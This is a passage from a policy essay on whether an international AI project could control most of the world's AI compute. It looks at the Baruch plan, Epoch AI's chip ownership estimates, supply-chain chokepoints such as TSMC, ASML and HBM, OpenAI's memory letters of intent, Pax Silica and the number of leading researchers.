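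Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. The most controversial change barred countries from using their Security Council vetoes to escape punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs, but only in stages and after the system of control was working.

The Soviet Union responded within days with a counter-proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing bombs first, and to set up controls afterwards. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors and stop its own project while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet Union also expected the United States and its friends to have a majority in the new authority. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed with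 no reliable way to check whether others were secretly building bombs.

Better drafting probably would not have saved the plan. In January 1946, months before Baruch presented it, Stalin had already told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. Kurchatov's reactor started in late December 1946, a few days before the UN commission voted for the American approach. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Soviet opposition in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

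MacAskill's plan for AI would face some of the same objections, since the United States would hold most of the votes. A country with a serious AI programme, such as China, would be giving up its own project for a minority position in someone else's.

### What carries over to chips

Some of the Trust's methods would suit an AI project. Within eighteen months, two governments gained control of nearly all current output of a strategic material, mostly by dealing with a few producers and the states that governed them. The two governments used long contracts, rights of first refusal and export controls, and gave the most important supplier a stake in the results. An AI project could offer similar terms to the countries where chipmakers are based.

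An international AI project would lack the Trust's advantage of surprise. Until August 1945 very few people knew why anyone would want large amounts of uranium, and by December Groves was warning of a worldwide trend towards nationalising it. He wanted his estimates kept secret even from citizens of the Trust's own countries, who might try to profit from them. Everybody in the chip industry already knows what AI chips are worth, and buying most of them would cost too much to hide in a general's bank account, as the Trust's spending was.

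In other ways chips favour a project more than uranium did. Uranium stays useful for years, and a bomb programme needs a roughly fixed amount to get started. The 100 tons found in Germany were as useful in 1946 as they would have been in 1940. A hidden stock of AI chips is soon out of date, so a rival who wants to stay near the frontier must keep getting new ones. But this helps only a project that is trying to keep a lead. If the aim is to stop anyone from ever training a system above some dangerous level, the amount a rival needs doesn't grow with the frontier, and even a modest supply may eventually be enough, as it was for the bomb.

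Ore and advanced chips differ most in how a rival can replace what it cannot buy. The Soviet Union could find more ore by sending out geologists and mine poor ore by sending in more workers. A country that cannot make advanced chips has to learn how, which is harder to speed up with labour alone.

The closer parallel in the atomic story is gaseous diffusion, a method of concentrating the kind of uranium that explodes. Uranium gas passes through filters with about a million tiny holes per square centimetre. Each pass separates only a little, so the first Soviet plant had 6,260 units connected in sequence, all of which had to run without interruption. Shamberg writes that only three countries mastered the technique after the United States: the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1956 and France in 1967. The later dates partly reflect how badly each country wanted it, but this skill evidently spread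 more slowly than access to ore.

Even so, the Soviet Union learned it within about four years. The American government had published an outline of its own methods in 1945, spies supplied much more, and about 200 German specialists came to help with uranium research. As late as 1948, Groves wrote that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, skill and scientists to come close to matching the Manhattan Project. The first Soviet bomb also did not need gaseous diffusion, because it used plutonium, which a reactor can make from ordinary uranium. A country that could not make the most advanced chips might find a way round them too, perhaps by using a much larger number of worse ones.

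## How much of the world's AI compute could one project gather?

The companies that train the best AI models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use chips that their parent companies own, but share these with their parents' advertising businesses and, at Google, with outside customers. A project that merged the leading developers would therefore get a much smaller share of the world's compute than one that took over the chips' owners.

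### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Google as the largest owner, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of the total.

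No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mainly from revenue and prices, and then how many went to each buyer. Nvidia, the largest maker, has told investors several times that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to help split that half between the customers, and checks the results against each customer's spending on buildings and equipment.

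Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. The combined share of the five owners is probably more reliable than any one company's, because Nvidia's statements limit the possible total.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for customers).

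| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million. The low ends add up to 4.3 million and the high ends to 8.8 million, but the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the true total is probably well inside that range.

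Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that capacity into a number of chips, using the mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling while OpenAI expanded. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives 1.64 million chips, which is close to the estimate based on capacity.

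The figure for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts from all of Google's working chips and guesses what share DeepMind gets. Its central guess is 46 per cent, with a range of 32 to 67 per cent. It calls its similar guess for Meta "pretty rough".

The calculations below start from the end of 2025 because it is the latest date with estimates of both who owned compute and who used it. Figures for 2026 exist only for the world as a whole. Headlines in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 2026 report that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. They also report that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's in-house chips in the third quarter, which is more than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

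### Merging the leading developers

If an international AI project absorbed all five developers in the table, its share of the world's compute would depend on how many chips were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips take weeks or months to install, so about 16 million were running if the delay was three months, and about 12 million if it was six.

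If 16 million chips were running, the merged developers would have 38 per cent of the world's compute. Their share would be 31 per cent if all 20 million were running, and 51 per cent if only 12 million were. The last figure is probably a little too high, because a longer delay would also leave Google and Meta with fewer working chips for their laboratories.

OpenAI and Anthropic account for almost half of the 6.1 million. The project would inherit rental contracts for those chips, which the cloud companies would still own. It would also inherit customers. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference for around a billion users, so the project would have to choose between serving them and using those chips for research. Dropping the users would free a lot of compute but lose the revenue that pays for it.

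The merger would leave 62 per cent of the compute, or about 9.9 million H100-equivalents, outside the project. That is sixteen times the 615,000 that SpaceXAI had when it competed at the frontier. Much of this compute is already used for other work, but a new competitor could bid it away from its current users. A merger alone would therefore be far from cornering the market, even though it would combine the best-equipped developers.

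The project would capture a larger share of the world's compute if it started later, because the market may become much more concentrated even without government action. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute between them and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. They couldn't outgrow the industry forever, because they would run out of other companies' chips to take over.

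The five developers and the five big owners are all American. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A project without American participation would have to rely almost entirely on new chips.

### Taking over the owners' chips

The project could instead buy or rent all the chips of the largest owners. The top five would give it 71 per cent of the world's compute. That figure already includes most of what OpenAI and Anthropic use, so the 38 per cent from a merger shouldn't be added to it. SpaceXAI owns most of its own chips, and adding those would bring the total to about 75 per cent.

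Most of the extra compute is already being used for other purposes. Google is the best example, because it has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. By the central estimates in Epoch AI's documentation, Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. DeepMind used 1.6 million of them, other cloud customers, including Anthropic, used about 1.1 million, and Google's other services, such as advertising, used the remaining 0.7 million.

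At Meta, roughly half of the working chips run recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that each person sees. Meta credits these systems with much of the recent growth in its advertising business, which is worth more than $200 billion a year, so it would want a great deal of money to switch them off. A project that bought the chips but left these systems running would gain no computing power for training.

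The displaced cloud customers would look for chips among the smaller cloud companies and in new production, pushing up the price of both. The remaining quarter of the stock would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, enough for six developers the size of SpaceXAI if anyone could assemble it. Its owners include CoreWeave, which rents chips to OpenAI, dozens of smaller cloud companies, and Chinese firms, which Epoch AI estimates hold just over 5 per cent of the world total.

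Companies will rent out even chips they installed for their own use if the price is high enough. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for itself, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025, and suspects that it includes a large premium.

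The hardware would be expensive but not impossibly so. An Amazon data centre that serves Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, replacing 71 per cent of a working stock of 16 million would cost about $570 billion. The owners would probably ask for much more, because they would be giving up the businesses that run on the chips. Belfield's estimate that nationalising the companies would cost trillions of dollars is a better guide to what they might want. A government could also try to requisition the machines or claim priority on them, which would depend more on its legal powers than on its budget.

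### Buying most of the new chips

AI compute is growing so fast that a project could ignore the existing stock and still own most of the world's chips before long. In 2025 the stock roughly tripled, which means that for every 100 units at the start of the year, producers added 200. If the project starts with a share *s* of the stock and takes a share *f* of the new chips, its share a year later is:

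new share = (*s* + 2*f*) ÷ 3

A project that merged the five developers would start with 38 per cent of the world's AI compute. If it then took 80 per cent of new production, after a year it would have 38 of the 100 old units and 160 of the 200 new ones, or 66 per cent of the total. After a second year it would have 75 per cent. Its share would approach 80 per cent but never pass it, because the stock would come to consist almost entirely of new chips, and the project would take only 80 per cent of those.

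A project that started with no compute and without the merger would have 53 per cent of the world's AI compute after one year and 71 per cent after two. The merger would add 13 percentage points to its share after the first year but only 4 after the second.

Each year, the gap between the project's share of the world's AI compute and its share of new chips is divided by the factor by which the total stock grows. If the stock triples every year, the 42-point gap shrinks to 14 points after one year and about 5 after two. If chip production is slower, the gap takes longer to close.

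| Growth of the world's stock each year | Project's share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 66% | 75% | 78% |
| 2.6-fold | 64% | 74% | 78% |
| 2-fold | 59% | 70% | 75% |
| 1.5-fold | 52% | 61% | 68% |

The second row is close to the pace of the past year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of new chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. It also sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so if the stock tripled in one year and spending then stayed level, the stock would still nearly double in the next.

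The table doesn't account for chips wearing out or becoming too inefficient to run. If a fifth of the old stock retired each year and production continued as in the first row, the project would have 68 per cent after one year instead of 66, and 77 per cent after two instead of 75. Retirement helps a project that is buying heavily because it removes chips that mostly belong to others. The effect is small while production is growing this fast, and Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its totals for much the same reason.

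Old chips also lose value because newer chips can be better at particular jobs than their peak speed suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew only 2.6-fold. A project with 75 per cent of the world's raw compute, mostly in old chips, might have much less than 75 per cent of the capacity for the work users wanted done.

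### Why the buying could never stop

If the project stopped buying when it had 75 per cent and the world's stock kept tripling each year, its share would fall to 25 per cent after one year and about 8 per cent after two. To keep its 75 per cent share, the project would have to take 75 per cent of each year's new chips.

Even if the project kept buying most new chips, outsiders' compute could still grow as their share of the total fell. Suppose the working stock is 16 million H100-equivalents, of which outsiders have 9.9 million, and it triples each year whether or not the project buys. If the project takes 80 per cent of new chips, outsiders have 16 million H100-equivalents after one year and 36 million after two. Their share falls from 62 per cent to 25 per cent over the two years, but their compute more than triples.

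Without the project, outsiders would have had about 89 million by then, so the buying does hold them back, but the delay is limited. If the project bought four-fifths of the world's new AI chips indefinitely, outsiders would in the long run have 20 per cent of the stock instead of 62 per cent, or about a third of what they would otherwise have had. With compute tripling every year, that would put them about a year behind.

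If the stock of AI compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the same purchases would eventually put outsiders nearly three years behind, though the delay would take longer to build up. Slow growth therefore makes the market harder to corner, but makes cornering it more useful. A single rival could fall less far behind than outsiders as a whole by gathering more of the chips that the project left.

### The cost of a dominant share

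Total spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI, or almost 1 per cent of world output. A four-fifths share would cost the project about $800 billion a year. Spending by the big cloud companies has been rising by about 70 per cent a year. If the whole industry kept to that pace, the project's bill would reach about $1.4 trillion in the second year and $2.3 trillion in the third.

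Some of this money is already being spent. If the merged developers were taking 38 per cent of new chips, they and their cloud companies were spending about $380 billion of the $1 trillion, and customers would keep covering part of that. The project would have to find the other $420 billion to buy chips that somebody else wanted.

Those figures assume that prices stay the same, but the project's buying would raise them. Before the project, the merged developers bought 38 of every 100 new chips. The project wants to leave outsiders only a fifth of new chips. With the elasticities from the earlier example, 0.2 for supply and 0.8 for the other buyers' demand, the price would have to roughly triple. Producers would then make 125 chips for every 100 they made before, and outsiders would get 25, down from 62.

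If the elasticity of supply is 2, the price rises by only about half, but producers make about 224 chips. The project has to buy 180 of them, and outsiders still get 45. In both cases the project spends seven or eight times as much on chips as the merged developers did, and in the second case it reduces outsiders' purchases by only slightly more than a quarter.

These elasticities are invented, and how far supply could respond depends on a few manufacturers. But even without an attempt to corner the market, competition for chips seems to have raised prices already. The cost of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was the expansion of Anthropic and OpenAI.

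Much of the AI hardware that will be produced in the next few years already has a buyer. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, about ten times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. An international project would have to outbid the two developers for this computing unless it merged with them and took over their plans.

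Timing could also help the project. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that capital spending by the five big owners would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep growing. If governments arrived with money when private buyers were running short of it, they might get a large share of the compute without bidding as high. They would also take on the job of sustaining the industry's growth, which Epoch AI doubts can continue for long unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

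MacAskill's training runs, three or ten times larger than the largest would otherwise be, would be much cheaper because they don't require most of the world's chips. If the largest run would otherwise use a whole data centre like the one at New Carlisle, a run three times the size would need 2.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 13 per cent of a working stock of 16 million and would cost about $105 billion to build. A run ten times the size would need 7 million, which is 44 per cent of the stock and would cost about $350 billion.

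The merged developers' 6.1 million would cover the smaller of these runs and leave about 4 million for customers and other research. They would fall a little short of the larger run, even if the developers dropped every customer. The project would need this much compute again as rivals caught up, but it could meet that need without buying any chips just to keep them from rivals.

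## Which suppliers in the chip industry would it have to control?

An AI chip is useless if any of its main parts is missing, so the project could hold rivals back by controlling just one step in production, provided nobody could get round it. It would not need to buy most of the world's chips. If rivals could get enough processors for 100 chips but enough memory for only 20, they could build only 20 chips. A step that only one or a few suppliers can perform is called a chokepoint. It is most useful to the project if those suppliers are in member countries and others would need years to copy them.

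### From lithography machine to data centre

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design AI chips and send the designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Foundries use light to print circuits onto wafers, thin discs of silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it.

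ASML is the narrowest chokepoint because it is the only supplier of the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, but controlling it would work slowly. Its machines last for many years, and TSMC and its competitors already own many of them. A foundry that couldn't buy more would struggle to expand but could keep making chips, unless ASML also stopped supplying spare parts and maintenance. Controlling TSMC would work much faster because the project's rivals would lose chips as soon as TSMC stopped taking their orders. Samsung and Intel also run advanced foundries, but neither could quickly replace TSMC.

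Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside it and supplies data very quickly. Makers build HBM by stacking chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make more than 90 per cent of the world's DRAM, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. The two Korean companies earned 79 per cent of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nearly $1 trillion in deals*.

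A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to open. Makers can produce more HBM sooner by making less ordinary DRAM, but they have less and less DRAM production left to cut. CSIS, a Washington policy institute, expects data centres to take about 70 per cent of the world's memory in 2026. In June, American carmakers, retailers, medical-device makers and other industries asked the Trump administration to deal with the shortage. If the project took still more memory, some of it would come from its own members' industries.

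The next step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory on a common base. TSMC does much of this work itself. The world's largest chip packaging and testing company, ASE, is Taiwanese too, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026).

Chip designers are easier to replace than factories. OpenAI has developed its own processor with Broadcom, but TSMC manufactures it and Samsung reportedly supplies the high-bandwidth memory, so OpenAI still faces both chokepoints. Nvidia matters to a project trying to corner the market mostly because it has already reserved so much manufacturing capacity and memory for its chips.

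The finished chips need electricity, which no project could corner. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 works out at roughly 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 16 million H100-equivalents working worldwide used about 17 gigawatts, or around 0.5% of the world's average electricity output of about 3,500 gigawatts.

But the project might not have enough electricity to run the chips it bought. If the world's stock of chips tripled in a year and the project took four-fifths of the new ones, it would need up to 28 gigawatts of extra power, about as much as 28 large nuclear reactors produce. Newer chips would reduce that somewhat because they do more computing with the same electricity. Even so, the project would need more new power in one year than Broadcom and its partners plan to finance for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

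GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. Data centres also need transformers and a connection to the grid. Many manufacturers, including Chinese ones, make transformers, so withholding them would not stop an excluded country for long.

Governments have some advantages over companies in securing electricity. In his note for Forethought, MacAskill suggests they could commission power stations, relax environmental and planning rules, or redirect existing electricity to the project. He would put half its data centres in the United States, partly because electricity is generally cheaper there and the supply is easier to expand. Chips that arrived before there was power to run them would sit idle, but rivals still couldn't use them.

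### Contracts that secure future supply

A supplier may not build a new factory just because current prices are high. Memory makers have been through many booms that ended in a glut, and a factory they start now may open after demand has fallen. The project could offer to take on some of that risk in exchange for the factory's output.

The simplest way is an advance purchase commitment, a promise to buy a set quantity in the future. MacAskill proposes that governments promise to buy a very large number of chips, which would make Nvidia and TSMC more confident about expanding. The promise is more convincing as a take-or-pay contract, under which the buyer pays for the agreed quantity even if it no longer wants it. For example, a memory company that builds a $20 billion factory might want a contract worth $8 billion a year for five years. If the factory costs $3 billion a year to run, the company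 has $25 billion left after five years and recovers its investment even if the memory market collapses.

Prepayment gives the supplier money before it produces anything, so it needs to borrow less, but the buyer may lose the money if the factory is late or never opens. The project could instead pay for the whole factory in return for the right to take what it wants of the output before anyone else can buy. The United States and Britain obtained a similar right, of first refusal, on Congolese uranium in 1944.

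Such contracts leave rivals with less memory if the company would have built the factory anyway. If it builds the factory only because the project pays, rivals get as much memory as before, and they fall behind only because the project is growing faster.

Paying for factories could still be much cheaper than buying chips. Ten memory factories would cost $150–200 billion, compared with about $800 billion for four-fifths of a single year's AI chips and data centres. The project would also have to pay for the memory itself. But it could sell its surplus to phone and computer makers instead of stockpiling it, as long as the contracts barred them from reselling it to rival AI developers.

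Current output is harder to get because other buyers have already reserved it. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reported in November 2026 that Samsung had sold all its HBM for 2027 and that SK Hynix had in effect committed its DRAM and HBM through 2029. A project that started buying in 2027 would have to pay existing customers to give up their reserved supply, merge with them, or rely on laws that give government orders priority.

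Some of the customers in that queue are very large. In July 2026, Samsung agreed to a five-year partnership with Broadcom worth $200 billion, and SK Hynix's parent group was pursuing deals worth $750 billion with Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Not all of this money is for memory. More than $500 billion of the SK figure is a letter of intent with Nvidia that also covers Nvidia's sales of its own chips to SK, and Samsung's partnership includes manufacturing and packaging.

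### OpenAI's letters of intent

In October 2025, OpenAI seemed for a while to have cornered a large part of the world's memory supply. Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI runs with Oracle and SoftBank. According to OpenAI's *Samsung and SK join Stargate*, the two companies planned to increase production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". DIGITIMES's *OpenAI's massive memory deal with Samsung and SK Hynix signals shift* put world output at about 2.25 million wafers a month, and many news reports therefore said that OpenAI would take 40 per cent of it.

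The two companies could not have supplied nearly that much at the time. Their combined capacity for all customers was 1.1–1.15 million wafers a month, so OpenAI would have needed about four-fifths of it. TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* also cites a Korean press calculation that 900,000 wafers was more than twice the world's HBM capacity.

The letters of intent were not legally binding, and OpenAI had not purchased the memory, according to Kotaku. Such letters usually record what companies hope to agree later. The figure of 900,000 also referred to possible future demand. South Korea's presidential adviser Kim Yong-beom connected it with orders in 2029, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix set to supply chips to OpenAI’s Stargate project* (2025). Samsung thought OpenAI's demand could "eventually" reach that level, according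 to TrendForce (2026).

An early estimate of the deal's value also suggests a much smaller quantity. The IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog puts the value at more than 100 trillion won, or about $71 billion, over four years. At 900,000 wafers a month, OpenAI would be paying only about $1,650 a wafer. CSIS gives projected memory sales of more than $223 billion for 2025. Even if DRAM made up only half of that, its makers would have earned about $4,100 per wafer. Uncut wafers, which OpenAI reportedly wanted, would cost less than finished memory, but probably not that much less. Whoever made the estimate must have expected OpenAI to take far fewer than 900,000 wafers a month for most of the four years.

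Neither Korean company appears to have announced any deliveries under the letters. The most specific report of supply, Business Day's *Samsung Electronics to supply HBM4 chips for OpenAI’s first in-house AI processor* (2026), says Samsung planned to supply up to 800 million gigabits of HBM in the second half of 2026. Samsung declined to comment.

An order of 800 million gigabits would take surprisingly few wafers. Burch (2026) estimates in *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* that the HBM for two of Nvidia's B200 chips uses about 30 per cent of a wafer. Two B200s have 384 gigabytes between them, and the order is for 100 million gigabytes, so it would need roughly 78,000 wafers. Spread over six months, that is 13,000 a month, or about 1.4 per cent of the famous figure. The newer type of HBM in this order may use more silicon, but even twice as much would be less than 3 per cent.

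OpenAI was also still looking for memory a year after the letters, which it would hardly have needed to do if it had secured two-fifths of the world's DRAM. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "very supply-constrained environment" in late 2026. He then visited Seoul with his head of hardware and met Samsung executives and the chairman of SK, but none of the companies announced a new supply deal.

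### Did the letters cause the memory shortage?

DRAM prices had risen by more than 600 per cent by February 2026, according to Burch. The rise began before the letters. In September 2025, Micron raised its prices by 30 per cent as cloud companies and AI developers set their data-centre budgets for 2026. Buyers had also run down their stocks earlier that year because American tariff policy kept changing. World DRAM stocks fell from nine and a half weeks of supply in July to three weeks in early December.

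Total demand for memory was much larger than OpenAI's. Annual spending on AI data centres by Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet was on course to triple between 2024 and 2026, from $217 billion to about $650 billion. Servers now account for 60–70 per cent of memory demand, up from about 30 per cent before the AI boom, according to analysts quoted in Fortune (2026). Nvidia also announced in October 2025, the same month as the letters, that it would start using a type of memory common in phones, which meant competing for supply with Apple and every maker of Android phones.

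OpenAI's actual purchases could have caused only a tiny part of the increase. An extra 13,000 wafers a month is about 0.6 per cent of world output. By the price rule given earlier, that would raise the price by only 6 per cent even if producers and other buyers hardly responded to price, so that the two elasticities added up to just 0.1.

The announcement probably raised prices more than the purchases did. A phone maker that believed OpenAI was about to take 40 per cent of the world's DRAM had good reason to order early and buy extra. Burch thinks the news pushed prices up further. The effect is hard to measure because the cloud companies' budgets and Nvidia's change of memory came at almost the same time, but the letters may well have made prices rise faster in late 2025.

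They do not explain why the shortage lasted. In early 2026, OpenAI cut its spending and cancelled a deal to extend its Texas data centre. *The Telegraph* reported that the cuts had lowered memory prices, but PC Gamer's *Report claims OpenAI spending cuts have hit memory prices* found little sign of cheaper computer parts. In November, SK Hynix was still telling analysts that its customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. If OpenAI had been the main cause, the shortage should have eased by then.

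Burch, who writes for an investment firm's research arm, raises the possibility that OpenAI was deliberately cornering memory, because people with plenty of memory in their own devices could run AI models there instead of paying OpenAI. She calculates that Stargate needs about 3 million wafers in total, while 900,000 a month would give OpenAI 10.8 million in a year. Her inputs, 3 million circuit boards at half a wafer each, give a need of only 1.5 million wafers, which would make the surplus even bigger. But there is a surplus only if OpenAI really buys 900,000 wafers a month. Nothing in the reported supply suggests that it has, and Burch also notes that production on that scale was unlikely much before 2029.

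An international project could raise prices in the same way before buying anything, because governments would have to debate its budget in public. It would do better to sign binding contracts with the main suppliers before announcing its full plans, though legislatures might not agree to that.

### Could a coalition do without Taiwan?

MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of his founding group to make China more likely to join, though Taiwan could apply for ordinary membership later. The group would still control most of the chokepoints, because its members would include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

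| Step | Main suppliers | Where they are based | Does the founding group hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Yes |
| Manufacturing of advanced chips | TSMC; also Samsung and Intel | Taiwan; South Korea and US | Only a small part |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea and US | Yes |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and ASE; also Samsung and Intel | Taiwan; South Korea and US | Only partly |
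| Chip design | Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Google | US | Yes |
| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | US, Germany, Japan | Yes |

Germany and Japan matter mainly for what they sell to the companies in the table. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors in ASML's machines, and Japan supplies chemicals and optics.

If the founding members acted together, they could probably stop most new frontier chips from reaching anyone they chose, except where a country made its own. Even if TSMC agreed to make processors for an excluded country, that country would still need HBM, almost all of which comes from South Korean and American companies. TSMC also relies on ASML's machines and on orders from American designers.

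Without TSMC, the group could not supply itself nearly as well. Its members would have American designs and Korean memory but far too few processors. Samsung offers Broadcom manufacturing, memory and packaging together, which would give the group a starting point, but replacing TSMC would take years. TSMC is investing $265 billion in factories in Arizona, which would be under American law whatever Taiwan's position in the project. Those factories would not soon replace the ones in Taiwan.

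Taiwan and the founding group could therefore do each other great damage, so a deal looks more likely than a confrontation. MacAskill wants the project to be first in line for TSMC's chips and to persuade the company to expand. Taiwan has shown that it will make such arrangements without belonging to a coalition. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* reports that in October 2026 Taiwan's economy minister said it would align some of its chip export controls with American ones because of commitments in a trade agreement.

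But a contract with TSMC might keep China from joining, even if the project had given up Taiwan's membership to bring China in. China would probably object to the project having priority access to TSMC's output almost as much as to Taiwan being a founder.

### What Pax Silica has agreed

Many of the countries on MacAskill's list already belong to Pax Silica, a coalition concerned with the chip supply chain. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories (Kertai, 2026, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*). The Netherlands signed in June, and Germany has also joined. Taiwan has not signed, but it takes part and endorsed the declaration in a joint statement with the United States.

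The members of Pax Silica have not agreed to enforce chokepoints, although the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some commentators have called it a club whose members could. In the founding declaration, which accompanies the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), they promise to cooperate on investment, infrastructure and the protection of sensitive technology, and to "endeavor to provide access" for trusted partners. The declaration does not give any member a quantity of chips, a place in a queue or a right of first refusal, and it does not bind the signatories as a treaty would.

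Its practical projects are small for the chip industry. The United States has set up a $250 million fund for infrastructure and critical minerals, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row*. That is less than 2 per cent of the cost of one memory factory. In Prokerala's *AI security* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, also listed $50 million for a logistics system in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University and an economic zone in the Philippines.

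Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and proposed five working groups, including one on supply-chain cooperation. The declaration does not allocate any supply either, but Helberg said it would help the signatories share information about where supply needs to be more diverse.

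The Netherlands and Germany were not among the ten. The Dutch government was still in dispute with Washington over ASML's exports when it joined Pax Silica, and it presented membership partly as a way to keep the country's leading place in the chip industry. Letting an international project decide who may buy ASML's machines would be a much bigger step than joining.

Diversification, one of the coalition's main aims, would make some chokepoints harder to control, because each supplier becomes easier to replace as members build more factories in more countries. A project might still gain if all the new factories were in member countries, but it would have to persuade more governments and companies to hold back supply at the same time. For now, companies allocate scarce memory through their own contracts.

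## Could one project hire most of the leading researchers?

A project could buy a company's chips without its staff's consent, but the company's researchers could resign after a merger. To keep most of the leading researchers, the project would have to offer them something they preferred to their alternatives, or leave them with few alternatives.

### How many people matter

Broad counts of the AI workforce include far more people than a project would need. One think tank, interface, tracks the movements of more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals. Zeki, an analytics firm that does not cover China, counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany, according to ThePrint. Most of them have probably never worked on a frontier model.

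A narrower group publishes at NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI conference. In 2025 it received more than 21,000 papers and accepted about a quarter of them. The Economist took a random sample of 600 and found almost 4,000 authors. At that rate, the accepted papers had about 35,000 authors, counting people more than once if they wrote several papers.

The teams that build frontier models are much smaller. The Economist also looked at 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, some of whom worked in marketing, design or management. If each of the five leading American developers relies on about that many people, the total is roughly 2,400. This is a guess based on one model, and the number who really know how to train such systems could be well under 2,000. Staff totals don't help much. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's include support workers whose counterparts at Google may not count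 as AI staff.

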